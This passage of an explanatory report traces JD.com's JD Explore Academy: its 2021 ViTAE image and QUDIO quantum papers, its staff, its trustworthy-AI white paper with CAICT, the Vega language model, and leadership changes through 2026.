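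The reduction in training data was more striking. Trained on a fifth of the pictures, ViTAE roughly matched T2T-ViT-7 trained on all of them, though it saw each picture five times as often and so needed no less computing. The researchers also added the new parts one at a time in shorter training runs. Accuracy rose from 68.7% to 69.8% with the multi-scale filters, to 71.7% with convolution beside attention in the reduction cells, and to 72.6% with the same arrangement in the normal cells.

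The paper is good, conventional academic work. The researchers used public photographs, not JD.com's product pictures, and did not discuss shopping. Better image recognition is useful to a retailer, but also to almost anyone else, so the paper is weak evidence that the academy was an arm of the business. It also isn't the kind of theory JD.com had promised, since it improves a network by experiment and doesn't try to explain why deep learning works. The researchers trained their models on eight graphics processors and wrote that limited computing resources had kept them from trying larger models, which is odd for an institute with such a large owner.

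### The quantum paper

Du and colleagues worked on variational quantum algorithms, in which an ordinary computer gradually adjusts the settings of a quantum circuit to reduce the error. To learn from n labelled examples, the ordinary computer has to query the quantum processor at least about n times per round of adjustments, and the usual schemes have only one quantum processor.

Their method, QUDIO, divides the examples among Q processors. A central server sends all of them the same settings, each processor makes W adjustments using its own share of the examples, and the server averages the results:

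θ(t+1) = (1/Q) × [θ₁(t, W) + θ₂(t, W) + … + θ_Q(t, W)]

It repeats this for T rounds. In principle, Q processors should finish in about 1/Q of the time one processor takes. The paper proves that on error-free machines the method approaches a solution at the same rate as a single processor, with a measure of the remaining distance shrinking in proportion to 1/√T.

Errors in real quantum machines add a term that grows with W and that more rounds do not remove, so it is better to average often on noisy machines. Ordinary distributed training averages less often because sending billions of parameters back and forth is slow, but quantum circuits of this kind have few parameters to send.

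The researchers tested QUDIO by using it to sort handwritten digits and estimate the lowest energy of a hydrogen molecule. In some runs, the speedup factor exceeded the number of processors. These were simulations, so they don't show how the method would perform on a network of real quantum chips.

This paper fits the account of a basic-research institute better than the rest of the academy's early output. It offers a proof and simulations, and no retailer could have used it in 2021. The authors noted that QUDIO would fit easily into cloud computing, which JD.com sells, but that is a distant commercial prospect. The paper does not count as research on decentralised computing, because the method depends on a central server.

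### Who worked at the academy

Besides Tao, Du is the only scientist the two papers list under the academy alone. The three interns, Xu, Zhang and Qian, were also affiliated with the University of Sydney. Jing Zhang, the remaining author of the image paper, is listed only under Sydney. The academy seems to have begun by extending Tao's Sydney research group. This was a sensible way to start quickly, but it fell well short of the worldwide recruitment JD.com had announced.

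The image paper lists Tao at both the academy and the University of Sydney, while the quantum paper from the same month lists him only at the academy. This fits the view that he kept a smaller role at the university after moving to JD.com.

The image paper acknowledges the Australian Research Council's support for Jing Zhang under grant FL-170100117. The money very probably came from Tao's Australian Laureate Fellowship, because the council uses the prefix FL for Laureate Fellowships and the next two digits match the year of his award. If so, the fellowship was still funding a researcher in Sydney three months after JD.com announced Tao's appointment.

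By the end of 2021, 13 months had passed of the three years JD.com had allowed for recruiting at least 18 leading scientists. Tao clearly counts towards that number. Du may or may not, since JD.com never explained how it would decide who counted. There is no known announcement of another senior appointment. This is some evidence against the idea that JD.com wanted the academy mainly to attract famous scientists, because a company with that aim would presumably have publicised each appointment. However, JD.com may have tried to recruit more of them and failed.

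A later company notice, *JD Explore Academy Excels at World's Top Robotic Arm Competition* (2022), gives larger numbers, crediting the academy with 18 patents in computer vision and its core members with more than 180 papers at leading AI conferences. It does not give the period covered, and the papers may include work from previous jobs. The notice also mentions two awards from the ACM's multimedia conference in October 2021, for a "digital human" that people can talk to and for software that analyses different media together. The digital human sounds closer to customer service than to basic theory. It also resembles the work of JD AI Research, so the company may have moved staff or credit between the two bodies.

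### The white paper on trustworthy AI

Within AI ethics, the academy had work to show only in trustworthy AI. Yang credits Zhou with the six principles of 2019, but in January 2020 Zhou wrote that there was "already consensus in the international community" about them. He connected them to JD.com's products. For example, research on customer-service chatbots focused on fairness and value alignment, while research on networked cameras and sensors was making AI explainable and accountable.

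The white paper, which came out on 9 July 2021 according to CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese AI White Papers*, has five "characteristics of trustworthiness" instead:

- reliable and controllable
- transparent and explainable
- data protection
- delineation of responsibility
- diversity and inclusiveness

Four of these roughly correspond to Zhou's robustness, explainability, accountability and fairness. Data protection is new, and Zhou's other two principles, reproducibility and value alignment, have no heading of their own. The word "controllable" probably comes more from Chinese policy than from Zhou. The preface quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in October 2018 that China must ensure the "security, reliability, and controllability" of AI.

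CAICT and JD Explore Academy recommended wider use of two technical methods, federated learning and differential privacy. In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each trains a copy on its own records and sends only the changes to a server, which combines them, much as QUDIO's server averages the settings of its processors.

Differential privacy adds random noise so that a result reveals very little about any one person. By the standard definition, a procedure M has this property at level ε if, for any two data sets A and B that differ in one person's record, and for any set of possible results R:

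Pr[M(A) is in R] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(B) is in R]

A smaller ε means stronger privacy but requires more noise, which makes the results less accurate. The white paper recommended both methods to help AI systems withstand cyberattacks. They are more useful against attempts to extract personal data than to trick a system into making mistakes.

The policy advice was for more Chinese legislation on trustworthy AI, commercial insurance for AI, and caution in researching artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most kinds of intellectual work. Zhou had sounded more relaxed 18 months earlier. He wanted regulation too, but argued that society could benefit from AI while working out the rules, as drivers had benefited from the Model T for some 60 years before the United States regulated seat belts. He also thought "AI supremacy" was a long way off. The caution about general AI may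 have come from CAICT, though the sources found don't show which of the two bodies wrote which part.

### How outsiders received it

*Beijing's Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn't So Dissimilar from the World's* (MacroPolo, 2021), by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy, is the fullest outside assessment found. He thought the five characteristics matched a framework from the consultancy Deloitte almost exactly and were close to the OECD's definition. The white paper also reviews foreign initiatives at length, including the G20's AI principles, White House executive orders and European regulation. Sheehan took this as evidence that foreign debates about privacy and safety reach Chinese policymakers, but he doubted that such indirect influence would curb the worst abuses.

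Sheehan was most interested in the advice on testing. Shared tests such as ImageNet had helped researchers measure and speed up progress in computer vision, and he thought tests of explainability or robustness might do the same for trustworthy AI. CAICT had already begun evaluating companies' products in April 2021. He expected the early tests to be crude, because the concepts were still vague, but thought testing could become an important part of regulation.

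JD.com called the document China's first white paper on trustworthy AI. It is safer to call it the first "high-profile" one, as Sheehan does. The OECD's catalogue of AI policies has included it since July 2025, in an entry titled *White Paper on Trustworthy AI* (2025). A national contact point submitted the entry, so the listing is evidence of official interest more than of influence abroad.

Writing a policy document with a ministry's think tank was a good way for JD.com to gain standing with the government, and it is the best evidence from 2021 for the reputation account. It is weaker evidence of an ethics programme, since there is no known ethicist on the academy's staff and no known published review of JD.com's own products.

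JD.com also did some work on the subject outside the academy. Zhou co-wrote *Trustworthy AI: From Principles to Practices*, a long review from October 2021 that is easy to confuse with the white paper. In the published version, the authors from JD.com give their affiliation as JD Technology, the company's technology business, and none lists the academy.

### Large models

JD.com's summary of 2021 also names a language model, Zhi Nu, which is the Chinese name of the star Vega. The company announced it in English as Vega v1 on 14 January 2022. In that notice, Yan (2022) reported that the model averaged 91.3 on GLUE, a set of nine tests of language understanding, ahead of entries from Microsoft, Facebook and Stanford University. It ranked first on four of the tests. GLUE already had a harder successor, SuperGLUE, so the result was more useful as publicity than as evidence of a scientific advance.

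Yan said the team came from the University of Sydney, Wuhan University and Beihang University in Beijing. Wuhan University credited the model to a "Trusted Artificial Intelligence Joint Research Center" that it ran with JD.com, and said the academy's computing cluster had made the training possible. The academy evidently had far more computing power by then than the image paper suggests. Yan wrote that the academy would research smart cities, supply chains and retail. These topics are much closer to the business account than those of the June 2021 papers.

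In February 2022, *ViTAEv2* (2022) expanded the image network to 600 million parameters. According to a notice on the developer site SegmentFault, the new version scored 91.2% on a version of ImageNet with corrected labels, compared with 87.0% for the larger network of 2021.

### What happened to the academy's leaders

Zhou left JD.com in November 2021, a year after he unveiled the academy, according to his curriculum vitae at Tsinghua University. He founded a company, Frontis.ai, the next month. Xu (2022) reported in *Former Head of JD.Com’s AI Research Institute Becomes Professor at Tsinghua University* that Tsinghua made him a tenured professor in May 2022. He has directed the Shanghai AI Lab since April 2024.

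Tao stayed longer, apparently into 2022, judging by his TWAS biography. By 2025 he was a professor at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, according to a conference programme from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN. The exact date he left JD.com has not been found, but the academy had another dean by August 2025. TAIBO's *Yan Zhijie, former head of Alibaba Tongyi Voice, joined JD Exploration Research* (2025), a report on the hiring of a new head for the academy's voice laboratory, named He Xiaodong, previously of JD AI Research, as dean. It is unclear whether He Xiaodong succeeded Tao directly.

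A month later, TMTPost reported that Richard Liu had become president. Liu may have replaced He, or the two may have held different posts with similar English titles.

The academy still existed in 2026. On 19 May that year, the Chinese news site DoNews reported that JD.com had appointed Wang Jiaqi to head a natural-language laboratory and Huang Haoyang to head another for images and multimodal AI, both reporting to the "deputy dean" Duan Nan. 新智元's *重磅！力压Gemini，中国开源全新交互AI模型* (2026) gives Duan's full title as deputy dean of 京东探索研究院 (JD Explore Academy). None of the sources found names the academy's dean in 2026.

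新智元 described one of JD.com's new open-source models that September. It processes live video and determines when to speak, and JD.com has put it into glasses for blind and partially sighted people. According to Duan, human judges in blind comparisons preferred it to Google's Gemini 87.9% of the time. The three laboratories named in 2025 and 2026, for voice, language and images, all work on AI, one of the academy's original six fields.
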